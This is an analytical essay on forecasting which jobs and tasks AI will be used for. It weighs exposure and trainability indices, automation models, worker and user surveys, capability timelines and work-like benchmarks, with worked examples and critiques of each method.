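The rubric in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) also includes how routine an activity is, how much data about it exists and how high the stakes are, and it weights all 23 criteria equally. Activities with lower stakes get a higher score. Low stakes don't make an activity easier for AI to learn, but they make mistakes easier to tolerate for whoever uses the result. The rubric therefore combines in one number how easily an activity can be scored in training and how well errors are tolerated on the job.

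That score varies little between occupations. The average is 3.47 out of 5, and the middle half of occupations lie between 3.40 and 3.50. Massage therapists score lowest at 2.78. Concierges and mechanical drafters share the top score of 3.9, with undertakers just behind. Single activities vary more, from 2.38 to 4.48, but averaging them over a whole job removes much of that variation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that few jobs, if any, consist entirely of suitable tasks, so firms would have to split up jobs and regroup the tasks to benefit. A sceptic could also say that an average of 23 opinions from non-specialists will end up near the middle whatever the job.

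The rubric measures only technical feasibility. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that it leaves out economic, organisational, legal and cultural influences on adoption, and that it needs updating as the technology changes.

### A score for what AI can practise

In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Philip Moreira Tomei and Bouke Klein Teeselink use the training argument to score every occupation in O*NET. They have an AI model rate each of 17,951 tasks on how feasible it would be to build a practice environment in which AI could learn it, using methods that exist now or plausibly will within five years. The current version uses Gemini 3.8 Flash for the ratings.

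The model first checks whether a task requires a body. About 44% of tasks do, and they score 0 with no further rating. The model scores each remaining task from 1 to 10, in whole numbers, on eight dimensions, and writes a reason before each score. The last column shows invented scores for a payroll clerk working out overtime pay from electronic timesheets.

| Dimension | What earns a high score | Overtime pay |
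|---|---|---|
| Verification method | A program can decide whether the result is right | 9 |
| Simulability | A digital copy of the setting is cheap to make | 8 |
| Observability | All the relevant information is in digital form | 8 |
| Variability | Each case resembles the last | 7 |
| Decision depth | Few decisions hang on earlier ones | 7 |
| Feedback | Signals of success are frequent and specific | 8 |
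| Tool access | Software can do the work by command, without clicking through screens | 9 |
| Output | The product can stand alone for grading | 9 |

The index takes the average of the eight scores, S, and stretches it to a scale from 0 to 100:

index = (S − 1) / 9 × 100.

The eight scores total 65, so S is 8.125 and the index is 7.125 / 9 × 100, or 79.2. An occupation's index is the average over its tasks, weighted toward those that O*NET rates as important. The model scores each task in the context of the occupation. "Prepare reports" scores high for a statistical assistant, who formats tables of numbers, and low for a chief sustainability officer, who has to weigh evidence and the wishes of interested parties.

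The formula's weakness is that it averages the scores, which allows a strong dimension to make up for a missing one. If the clerk's verification score fell from 9 to 1, so that even experts could not agree on the right answer, the index would fall only from 79.2 to 68.1. Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend equal weights by arguing that a task AI can verify but not simulate is no easier to learn than one it can simulate but not verify. But that is a reason to use the lowest score, or to multiply the scores, instead of averaging them. The eight scores tend to rise and fall together, and a single common factor accounts for 69% of their variation, so lopsided cases like this one are probably rare.

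The choice of rater affects the index less than it affects the 2023 exposure scores. When Tomei and Klein Teeselink gave the same rubric to two other recent models, the occupation scores correlated at about 0.97 and the task scores at 0.87 to 0.90. Part of that agreement comes from the gate, since the models agree more than 93% of the time on whether a score is zero.

### How far it differs from the 2023 scores

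Across all occupations, the index of what AI can practise correlates at 0.912 with Eloundou and colleagues' middle score, which rates what a language model can speed up. When Tomei and Klein Teeselink remove the tasks that fail the physical gate and recalculate both measures, the correlation drops to 0.379, and the variance explained falls from 83% to 14%. In an earlier version of the index, which used an older rating model, the correlation dropped even more sharply, from 0.88 to 0.15.

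Most of the agreement between the two measures comes from physical jobs such as roofing and dishwashing, which both rank lowest. Their forecasts for desk work largely differ, so a survey of desk tasks could show whether the text view or the checking view predicts AI use better.

The other versions of the 2023 score complicate this. Among digital tasks, the index correlates at 0.549 with the direct score but at 0.005 with the broad score. The near-zero correlation is partly due to ties. With physical tasks removed, 294 of the 847 remaining occupations have the highest possible broad score, so the score can't rank them against each other. Ties don't explain the correlation of −0.102 with the middle score from human raters.

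Railroad conductors and nuclear reactor operators have low middle scores but rank high on the index, because much of their work is monitoring and control, and instruments show at once whether it is going well. The reverse is true of microbiologists. Language models can help with their papers and reports, but no simulation can easily show whether a hypothesis about a microbe is true. If the checking view is right, AI use should eventually spread faster through control rooms than the text view suggests.

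Nobody yet knows whether the index predicts AI adoption. Tomei and Klein Teeselink compared their rubric with confirmed cases of deployment, but they have not tested the index against observed adoption, a test they name as a next step. They also say that costs, wages and legal limits will affect whether and when anyone automates a high-scoring task.

### What people build agents for

The published skill files for AI agents allow a partial test of this view. Lee and colleagues averaged each task's similarity to all of their roughly 888,000 files, then averaged the scores within each of 748 occupations. Computer programmers have the highest average, at 0.191, and oral surgeons the lowest, at 0.041.

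This ranking of occupations has a correlation of 0.562 with the earlier version of the feasibility index, 0.469 with the broad score and 0.256 with a measure of Claude use. Lee and colleagues explain these differences by the effort involved. Asking a chatbot something takes almost no effort, so people try it on everything, but they write out a routine for an agent only where they expect it to do the job reliably. If they are right, agent building should follow what AI can learn more closely than chat does.

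Most people who publish on GitHub are software developers, and this bias raises the 0.562 correlation. Half of the twenty top occupations are computing jobs, from programmers to database architects, and computing jobs also score high on the feasibility index. But the bias can't explain the order of the three correlations on its own. Programmers are just as over-represented among Claude's users, which should raise the correlation with Claude use too, yet that correlation is the lowest of the three.

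The low figure for Claude is probably also due to ties. At least half of the occupations have a Claude score of zero, and a ranking with that many ties can't match any other ranking closely. The gap between the index and the broad score is also small. After accounting for wages and education, the feasibility index explains about 58% of the differences in agent building, the broad score about 55% and Claude use about 50%.

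Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis with about 53,000 skills from the marketplace of Manus, an AI agent product, and got much the same results. This makes it less likely that a quirk of GitHub explains the results, but it doesn't remove the bias towards early adopters, who presumably write most of the skills on both sites.

A more serious problem is that averaging similarity over all the files can favor a vague resemblance to many files over a close match to a few. Suppose 1% of the files match a task almost perfectly, with a similarity of 0.9, and the other 99% are unrelated to it, with a similarity of 0.05. The task scores 0.059. Another task that no file covers, but that has a similarity of 0.12 to all of them, scores twice as high. Vague office language resembles many files, which may be why management analysts rank third and industrial production managers seventh. The measure therefore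 partly reflects how much a job description sounds like the descriptions programmers write.

Lee and colleagues also compare occupations across the whole economy, including surgeons and roofers, so the physical gate helps the feasibility index just as it does in the comparison with the middle score. A correlation for desk jobs alone would be much better evidence about checking, but they don't report one.

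One finding from Lee and colleagues bears on desk work. Agent building rises with pay among occupations that need a bachelor's degree or less, but falls as pay rises among those that need a master's degree or more, even after adjusting for the broad score. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether these professionals are unable to write their work down as a routine or prefer not to. They suggest watching whether the gap closes as agents improve. If it does, the obstacle was technical, and if it doesn't, the professionals are choosing to keep the work.

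### When use produces the training data

So far a checkable result has come first and uptake has followed. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research, add a link in the other direction, because doing a task also produces data for training AI to do it. In their model, the output that a machine gets from a task is

f × D^η,

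where D is the data collected on the task so far, η is a number between 0 and 1 that makes each further piece of data worth less than the last, and f measures how well data on this task turns into ability. A human worker's output per hour is the same for every task. Firms give the task to whichever is cheaper, and every unit of output adds to D.

Citing Karpathy, Farboodi and colleagues suggest that useful data may accumulate faster for a more verifiable task, which has the same effect in the model as a higher f. For example, suppose η is ½ and a machine has to reach an output of 10 before it is cheaper than a person. If f is 1, the machine needs 100 units of data. If f is ¼, it needs 1,600, so a fourfold disadvantage in learning from data means it needs sixteen times as much data.

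In the simplest version of the model, AI learns each task only from that task's own data. Farboodi and colleagues then let data from one task improve AI at others. If data from a few closely related tasks helps a lot within that group but only a little elsewhere, AI quickly takes over the group, while people go on doing most other work for a long time. If all tasks are linked, even weakly, machines eventually do everything, but the last tasks take very long to automate. Firms keep people on those tasks as long as they are cheaper, even where a machine could do the work.

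If using AI creates the data that improves it, tasks that are easy to check may pull further ahead as people use AI for them more, and forecasts based on today's uptake would understate the eventual gap. Spillovers work against this, and Farboodi and colleagues treat their strength as an open question.

They also discuss how companies get around a lack of data when AI can't yet do a task at all, by hiring lawyers, doctors and bankers to produce examples for it to learn from. These examples serve the same purpose as Wei's answer key but cost much more. The practice suggests that an expensive enough task will get its training data even if nobody can check the results cheaply.

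The model contains no figures on actual use. In it, either a person or a machine performs the whole of each task, whichever is cheaper. It therefore covers automation but leaves out assistance, such as when a worker asks AI for a draft and keeps only part of it.

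## The view that relationships, responsibility and the rest of the job hold AI back

People who hold the third view object that tasks can rarely be separated as cleanly as in Farboodi and colleagues' model. Someone who hires a solicitor to sell a house gets searches, letters, a phone call when the buyer wavers, and a person to blame if the paperwork is wrong. Even if AI drafted every letter, the seller would still want the solicitor for the rest of the job.

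But the solicitor may be drafting those letters with AI. The claim that relationships stop AI from replacing a person, which limits automation, is separate from the claim that they stop that person from using AI, which limits assistance. If only the first is true, clients keep their solicitors, but a survey could still find solicitors using AI all day. High AI use in jobs full of clients is therefore evidence against the claim that relationships limit assistance, but little evidence on whether they prevent replacement.

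### Four meanings of a relationship

Sometimes a customer wants a person to be there. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas argues that as machines make goods cheaper, people will spend more on services in which a person is part of what they pay for, such as teaching, nursing and hospitality. By his account, Starbucks used automation to run its cafés with fewer staff, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per café. Its chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups, but also ceramic cups and better seats, so customers may have missed comfort as much as contact with staff.

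Imas and Graelin Mandel also ran an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Bidders valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy, and an AI-generated print 21% more. Buyers don't need to meet anyone to receive a print, so the difference came from who or what had made it. This is a good argument that a relationship can limit assistance as well as automation. An artist whose buyers pay less after learning that AI helped has a reason to avoid using it or to hide that they did.

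A client may also trust one particular adviser. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano, takes this argument from Kenneth Arrow. Buyers cannot inspect information before buying it, because once they have inspected it, they already have it. They therefore rely on a seller who will still be around tomorrow and would lose her reputation by cheating them, whereas an AI agent has no reputation to lose. If Garicano is right, trust should matter most for work that is hard to check, because buyers rely on the adviser's reputation instead. However, the company selling the AI agent does have a reputation, and many people already trust an app with their savings.

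A worker can be responsible to people she has never met. An auditor signs accounts that banks and regulators will rely on, and she carries the legal risk if they are wrong. Frey and Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94% probability of automation, yet Garicano points out that 1.6 million Americans still do the job and that official projections show 5% growth by 2034. The same projections show a 6% fall for the clerks who record the transactions. He makes a similar case for managers, who have to decide what happens when, for example, the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day and the contract doesn't settle it. He argues that both will accept the decision more easily if the manager can lose her job over it.

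People who will answer for an error have reason to check AI's work more carefully, and a slow check can wipe out the time that AI saves, as in the earlier example of the hour-long task. Responsibility should therefore reduce AI use most where a proper check takes nearly as long as the work. The same applies to doctors worried about medical liability.

The last meaning is knowledge that nobody has written down. Autor and Thompson (2025) give the example in *Expertise* that most professionals file their own travel expense claims, although the task is easy and dull, because only the traveller knows why she spent the money. Garicano adds that people sometimes keep such knowledge to themselves because sharing it would weaken their bargaining position. He also reports that a Chinese customer service firm that had used its own AI model for two years still needed human agents to notice what a customer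 was not saying.

But unwritten context can also increase AI use. The traveller can photograph her receipts and dictate the reasons in a few sentences, which may be quicker than explaining them to an assistant. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows in theory that a job can widen when operating the machine takes context that the person in the job already has. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a report by OpenAI and the online freelance marketplace Upwork, provides some evidence of this. Of the work-related ChatGPT messages that OpenAI could assign to an occupation's tasks, 43.5% involved a task that traditionally belongs to an occupation other than the user's.

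Content writing makes up 14.5% of the ChatGPT conversations that Chin and colleagues sampled but about 1.3% of Upwork's job posts. Postings for it fell more than twice as fast as postings overall between early 2023 and early 2025. A shop owner who knows her products can now ask ChatGPT for copy that she would once have had to brief a freelancer to write. The need for context may therefore discourage people from hiring freelancers rather than from using AI.

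### Jobs whose tasks multiply

A job's tasks may also depend on each other. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model in which the quality of each step multiplies the quality of the others, so one bad step spoils the whole product. He named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the model to jobs that AI can partly take over, and Imas explains the argument step by step in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*

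In an invented example, a financial planner spends eight hours on each client, divided between writing a plan and discussing it with the client. Each hour she spends on a task adds one point to its quality, and the value of her work is the two scores multiplied together. She does best by splitting her time evenly, which gives 4 × 4 = 16, whereas a split of five hours and three gives 15. If AI writes the plan, she can spend all eight hours on the discussion.

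| Who writes the plan | Quality of plan | Quality of meetings | Value | Gain from one more point in the meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| A poor AI | 1 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| A middling AI | 3 | 8 | 24 | 3 |
| A good AI | 6 | 8 | 48 | 6 |

Leaving aside what the AI costs, the firm gains from any AI that writes plans of quality above 2, half the planner's own standard, because the hours it frees improve the meetings. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. Automating the plan can also make the meetings more valuable, as the last column shows. With the good AI, each extra point in the meetings multiplies a plan of quality 6 instead of 4. With the middling AI, total value rises, but an extra point in the meetings is worth less than before. The effect on the meetings therefore depends on whether the AI writes better plans than she did.

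In general, suppose a worker has h hours and n tasks, and produces a points of quality per hour. The value of her work is

(a × h / n)^n

before automation. If AI takes over k of the tasks at quality θ, the value becomes

θ^k × (a × h / (n − k))^(n − k).

Because the planner's two qualities multiply, the poor AI halves the value of her work. If they added up, it would be worth using, since 1 + 8 is more than 4 + 4. Firms are therefore likely to reject weak AI in jobs whose tasks depend closely on each other, then adopt it readily once it is good enough. An exposure score that averages over tasks misses this difference because it treats the tasks as if they added up.

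The model's most doubtful assumption is that the eighth hour with a client does as much good as the first. If hours beyond the fifth add nothing, the middling AI gives 3 × 5 = 15, less than the planner achieved alone. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans expects focus effects mainly in professional services, medicine and management, where judgment can be the bottleneck, and more direct replacement in clerical work.

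Gans and Goldfarb also show that firms may adopt AI in jumps even if the technology improves smoothly, because automating one task changes the return on automating the next. Imas gives a related reason. Suppose it costs $10 million to automate one task. If the worker still has 19 other tasks, the firm saves some of her time, but if it was her only remaining task, the firm saves her whole salary. A reader inferred in a comment on his essay that a job with many tasks may look safe until only one is left, and then disappear very quickly.

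By this reasoning, current AI use is a poor guide to future automation in jobs with few tasks. Truck drivers don't use generative AI to drive, but long-haul driving is close to a single task, so haulage firms have a strong incentive to automate it. Imas notes that companies such as Aurora Innovation already run driverless trucks on limited routes.

### A neighbouring task can draw AI in

The rest of a job can also lead people to use AI for a step they would otherwise do themselves. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. If AI does several steps in a row, the worker checks only the last result, so adding a step to the chain requires no extra checking.

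Suppose an analyst can run an analysis by hand in 20 minutes. AI could run it, but checking the result would take her 25 minutes, so she would do this step herself if it were the only one. AI can also draft the report, which she can check in 15 minutes. Suppose AI gets the analysis right 80% of the time and the report right 90% of the time, and she reruns AI's work until the report passes her check. If she does the analysis by hand and AI drafts the report, the expected time is 20 + 15 / 0.9, or about 37 minutes. If AI does both, the chance of success on each attempt falls to 72%, but the expected time is only 15 / 0.72, or about 21 minutes. The saving depends on her spotting a wrong analysis by reading the report, which is a strong assumption because a fluent report can hide errors in the analysis.

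Demirer and colleagues tested the idea by combining the human ratings from Eloundou and colleagues with records of Claude use. O*NET doesn't list tasks in the order people do them, so they took the order from business processes that practitioners had documented, and separately had a language model put each occupation's tasks in order. In both datasets, the steps people do with AI are consecutive more often than chance would produce. When similar steps appear in different workflows, people are more likely to use AI for a step if they also use it for the neighbouring ones. This may be partly because workers in certain workflows use AI more for everything.

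They also found that, among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, people use AI for fewer steps when the exposed ones are scattered. The letting agent's viewings, for example, interrupt her text work, so AI can't do several steps in a row. Contact with people can therefore reduce AI use even for steps that involve no contact.

### The tasks that software left behind

How tightly a job holds together depends on how much would be lost by separating one task from the others. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, by Garicano, Li and Wu, treats this loss as the main thing that exposure scores leave out. Garicano's essay calls a job a weak bundle if the loss is small and a strong one if it is large. Travel agents had a weak bundle because customers could book their own flights online without losing much. Employment in the trade is more than 60% below its dot-com peak. The remaining agents mostly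 plan elaborate trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025.

In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson compare the tasks left to accounting clerks and inventory clerks after automation. Accounting clerks used to record transactions and reconcile bank statements, while inventory clerks checked stock against specifications and computed prices. Computers took over this routine work, leaving accounting clerks mostly with problem-solving that needs training and inventory clerks mostly with counting, weighing and stocking. They report that, as a result, pay rose by 39% and employment fell by 32% among accounting clerks, while pay fell by 13% and employment rose by 175% among inventory clerks.

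The tasks left to clerks after automation had little in common. Accounting clerks kept judgment and inventory clerks kept lifting, and neither job was saved by customers wanting a relationship with the clerk. The accounting clerks' remaining work was hard to automate because nobody could write down the steps, which matters less with today's AI. Explaining why two ledgers disagree, for example, is now a task with text as its input and output. Proofreading is a similar case. In a talk described in Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs*, Autor said that proofreading used to mean checking spelling and now means helping people write, but help with writing is one of the things workers most often use AI for.

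Autor and Thompson also assume that every worker in an occupation must do all the tasks that machines haven't taken over. They don't model why, but suggest that work is harder to split when people have to explain things to each other or be in the same place. AI may make the explaining easier. In his paper on task bundling, Gans finds that AI that only helps people pass on context can change which tasks belong to which job without automating anything. He also finds that a tight bundle of tasks may protect the most expert job while the less expert job that included the automated task disappears.

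### What clients still pay people to do

Upwork's job posts give a rough test of both claims, because they show which work clients still hire another person to do. Chin and colleagues compared the mix of ChatGPT use in late 2025 with the mix of Upwork postings in early 2023, across 63 kinds of work. In 43 of them, the pattern was consistent with people replacing freelancers with ChatGPT. Work that made up a larger share of ChatGPT use than of Upwork postings lost share on Upwork, while work that made up a smaller share gained. The other 20 showed the opposite pattern.

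Clients still hire people for finished products. Video and animation make up about 1% of ChatGPT conversations but 10% of postings. Clients may want someone who is responsible for the result, but ChatGPT is also a poor substitute for video-editing software, so the text view explains this case equally well. Legal work is a better example of responsibility because much of it consists of text. Postings for corporate and contract law, and for international and immigration law, each grew by more than 0.4 percentage points as a share of all postings between early 2025 and early 2026, though the figures don't show why clients wanted a lawyer.

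Customer service and technical support account for 6.5% of ChatGPT conversations but 1.2% of postings, so contact with customers doesn't keep people from using AI for the work.

The clearest support for treating the two claims separately comes from postings where clients want AI skills or tools, or want someone to improve AI output. These postings have fixed-price budgets about 52% higher than other postings of the same kind in the same month. The clients are paying for a person whom they expect to work with AI.

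### What people say they want

Surveys of preferences can show whether people hold back from AI because a task involves others. For *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 202 American workers rate 171 tasks they knew well, on statements such as whether the task requires responding to other people's emotions. They used GPT-4o to extend the ratings to 10,131 tasks, then compared tasks that score high and low on an index of AI exposure derived from patents. Workers associated the low-scoring tasks more with emotional awareness, in-person contact, building relationships and social connection, and the high-scoring ones more with creativity, happiness and freedom. The four relational differences remained when the researchers used only the human ratings.

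This result supports the third view less than it seems to, because the index records what inventors have tried to patent, not whether workers want or use AI for these tasks. The result shows that AI inventors have focused less on relational work, perhaps because customers want a person or because such tasks are hard for machines.

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults who had used AI what they wanted it to do. Between April and July 2026, each participant considered nine tasks from different areas of life, such as travel, work, personal finance and mental health. Participants said how much of each task they would want AI to do if it could do all of it, from "none" to "the entire amount". They also rated how much they trusted an AI agent to complete the task, how much the result affected their own well-being or identity,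 and how much the task affected people they cared about.

Trust was by far the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted. One more point of trust on a five-point scale roughly tripled the odds of choosing a higher level of automation (an odds ratio of 3.03). For someone with a 41% chance of answering "a lot" or "the entire amount", the average across the survey, one more point of trust would raise that chance to 68%. Effects on identity and on other people's well-being made no significant difference. In the main statistical model, moving from the lowest to the highest rating for effects on others lowered the wish for automation by less than 0.1 points out of 4, while the same move for trust raised it by 1.9 points.

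The result appears to count against the view that people protect tasks because others depend on them, but trusting an AI to do a task and wanting it to do the task are closely related attitudes, and people reported both about the same task in the same survey. They were also reporting their own confidence in a machine, which is different from a client's trust in a particular adviser.

The statistical model may also understate the effect of relationships. It compares tasks within each area of life, so it leaves out differences between areas such as travel and emotional support. It also holds trust constant. If people trust AI less with tasks that affect their families, the model counts that reluctance mostly as an effect of trust, leaving little for the question about others' well-being to explain. The respondents were thinking mostly of their own errands and decisions, so the survey provides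 little evidence about what a paying client would accept.

Respondents' written answers suggest that they wanted help from AI more than to avoid it. In about two thirds of the usable answers, they asked for help or collaboration. In nearly half, they asked for AI to carry out the task, and in a quarter they asked for both. One respondent wanted AI to find a time for an appointment but to ask for approval before confirming it. Wheeler and colleagues cite a study of 844 work tasks by Shao and colleagues, in which workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than experts thought necessary.

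### Emotional support from a chatbot

People confide in chatbots, which they would be unlikely to do if relationships kept them from using AI. Researchers have also linked chatbot use to changes in loneliness and emotional dependence. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, however, mental health and emotional support was the area people least wanted to automate. Respondents wanted no AI at all in 31.8% of these cases, compared with 10.4% for travel, and wanted AI to do everything in only 10.0%. They also trusted AI least in this area.

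By the same figures, they wanted AI to do at least a little in 68% of cases. Among those open to AI who described how it should help with emotional distress, 91.9% asked for support or collaboration, and one wanted "a sounding board". These are stated wishes from people who already used AI, and they don't show how many would actually confide in it. They are still strong evidence against the claim that a relationship stops people from using AI. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI replaces people, because someone can talk to a chatbot and to a friend about the same problem. To test for replacement, researchers would have to find out whether people who confide in a chatbot then talk less to friends or therapists.

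The four meanings help explain why this use is possible. Someone using a chatbot privately knows her own history and can supply whatever context she likes. She needs nobody's consent, no professional has to answer for what the chatbot writes, and she may prefer that nobody else is there. A counselling service that offered its clients a chatbot would have to replace what the counsellor knows about them, win their trust, and decide who is responsible for bad advice.

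## The view that capability decides and task structure matters less each year

Some obstacles to using AI have disappeared as models improved, such as difficulty with searching the web and handling long documents. People who hold the capability view expect the remaining obstacles to disappear too. They agree that AI does worse on long tasks, on tasks that depend on unwritten background knowledge, and on tasks whose results are hard to score. But they attribute this to the limits of current models, which improve every few months while the tasks stay much the same. They therefore prefer to forecast AI use from scores on demanding tests rather than from a description of the work.

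The letting agent keeps her records in an accounting program, so on the text view somebody has to connect that program to a model before AI can chase late payments. An AI agent that operates the program on screen, as she does, needs no such connection, so this obstacle might disappear. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of this kind of computer work, compared with 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. Such an agent could also search a cost estimator's old project folders, but it would not have access to what he remembers.

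This view holds that AI will soon be able to do nearly all desk work and that people will use it for whatever it can do. Forecasters mostly argue for the first claim. If AI could do every desk task, capability would no longer help predict which tasks people use it for. AI would be equally able to estimate costs and judge feasibility, for example, so any difference in how much people used it for those two tasks would have to come from something else.

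### A forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, holds a strong version of the first claim. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They expect an AI researcher that outperforms the best human researchers to arrive during 2027. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

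Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI helps with the research. They calculate that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. The surprise is a reason both to expect faster progress and to trust their model less.

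These forecasters no longer rely only on test scores. Their original method used METR's time horizons, which give the length of coding task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what length of task would show that AI can replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite length would. So the forecasters added revenue and the speed-up programmers get from AI, two measures that depend on people using AI.

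Their simple version of the speed-up method assumes that the gain, the speed-up minus 1, doubles at a steady rate:

gain after t months = gain now × 2^(t / d),

where d is the doubling time. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are a speed-up of 2 now, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 at the point where a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the date is May 2028. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks that is too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 moves the date back by about a year. Anthropic's own staff reported a speed-up of 4.

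So far the group has been right about the direction of AI progress but has overestimated its speed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Their forecasts also change a lot. Kokotajlo's median date for the AI programmer moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and by August it was November 2027. These forecasts are about what AI can do, so even a perfect record would not settle the second claim.

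### From tests to jobs

A test score describes a model, so a forecaster needs some way to get from models to jobs. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans built the best-known link. For their 2021 index they took ten applications in which AI had been advancing, such as image recognition, translation and strategy games, and asked crowdsourced workers how closely each one relates to each of 52 human abilities in O*NET. Adding up an ability's ten answers gives its exposure, A. O*NET also rates how important each ability is to an occupation, I, and what level of it the job requires, L. The occupation's exposure is the weighted average

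sum of (A × L × I) / sum of (L × I).

In an invented example, written comprehension has an exposure of 1.0, close-up vision 0.8 and trunk strength 0. If a proofreader's weights (L × I) for these abilities are 20, 15 and 5, her exposure is (20 + 12 + 0) / 40, or 0.8. A roofer with weights of 5, 10 and 25 has an exposure of 13 / 40, or about 0.33.

Researchers can update the method as the technology changes, and in 2023 Felten and colleagues published a version that counts only language modelling. But the 2021 index gives all ten applications equal weight, so a model that went from poor to excellent at translation would not change anyone's score. The index also rates abilities for a whole occupation, so an engineer gets one score that covers both estimating costs and judging feasibility. Rai found that the index mostly separates desk work from manual work. Surveys are needed to test whether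 it predicts reported use.

### Tests that resemble work

Newer tests give AI pieces of real work instead of measuring its abilities. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, chosen for their high total pay, in nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of American GDP. Workers in each occupation supplied 30 tasks. AI receives everything it needs for a task and produces a finished product, such as a legal brief, which experts compare with a professional's version. According to *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, AI wins more than half of these comparisons in some occupations.

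The Remote Labor Index, also from 2025, tests AI agents on whole projects collected from freelancers, and the agents could complete fewer than 3% of them. The paper attributes the conflict with GDPval partly to each test having its own made-up set of tasks. A simpler explanation is that a GDPval task is like a worker's request for one document, while a Remote Labor Index project is like a whole job handed over by a client. If so, GDPval measures something closer to assistance and the Remote Labor Index something closer to automation, and both results can be right. This would also explain why clients on Upwork still hire people for video and animation.

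Both tests depend on people to supply the tasks, which is expensive. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of GDPval's questions at more than $500,000 and the cost of those in EconEvals, the team's own Stanford project, at less than $1,000. The team searched 4.5 million public chatbot conversations for requests that match O*NET activities, and found at least 50 requests each for 143 of the 2,087 activities. For the rest, an AI model writes the requests in the role of a worker. Another model then judges whether each answer is better or worse than a reference answer.

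Models differ most on activities that involve advice or instruction and least on checking and record-keeping. If the judge is right, a better model adds little for someone who keeps an inventory up to date, so rising capability should increase AI use less there than in work like technical guidance.

The most recent tests come from Epoch AI, which tried models on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (October 2026) gave models tasks that the staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held the results to the same standard as a colleague's. The models had to find the context and use the tools themselves. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (November 2026) tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, and none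 met the standard for an employee. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the main findings.

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but on Epoch's own tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. A forecaster using only the index would have missed this difference. However, Epoch is a small research group, and its standard for published work is probably stricter than what most people expect of a draft email.

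Such tests cover only part of the work in most jobs. Ethan Mollick, a management professor, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He adds that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

### Does length stop AI?

Many people expect AI to fail on long tasks because one mistake can spoil all the later steps. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 41 models on 6,648 O*NET tasks. The tasks involve text, and GPT-4 had estimated that AI could save at least 10% of the time on them. Workers with experience of each task graded more than 60,000 answers on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 means that a manager would accept the answer without edits. Of these answers, 60% scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8 (average worker quality),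 and 27% scored 9 (better than an average worker).

To measure the effect of length, Mertens and colleagues fitted the curve

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β × log₁₀(T),

where p is the chance of success and T is how long the task takes a person. They found β to be −0.27, so making a task ten times longer lowers success by about 6.6 percentage points. METR's data, mostly from programming, give a much steeper −1.08. The table applies both slopes to a model that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks.

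| Time the task takes a person | Success with a slope of −0.27 | Success with a slope of −1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 66% | 82% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 60% |
| 10 hours | 53% | 34% |
| 100 hours | 47% | 15% |

If success falls steeply as tasks get longer, a forecaster could list the tasks that are short enough for AI now and expect people to use it for longer ones as models improve. Length is a poor guide to which tasks AI can do if the slope is shallow. Newer models raised success by about the same amount on short and long tasks, which fits the claim that capability improves everywhere at once. But larger models did better than small ones mainly on short tasks.

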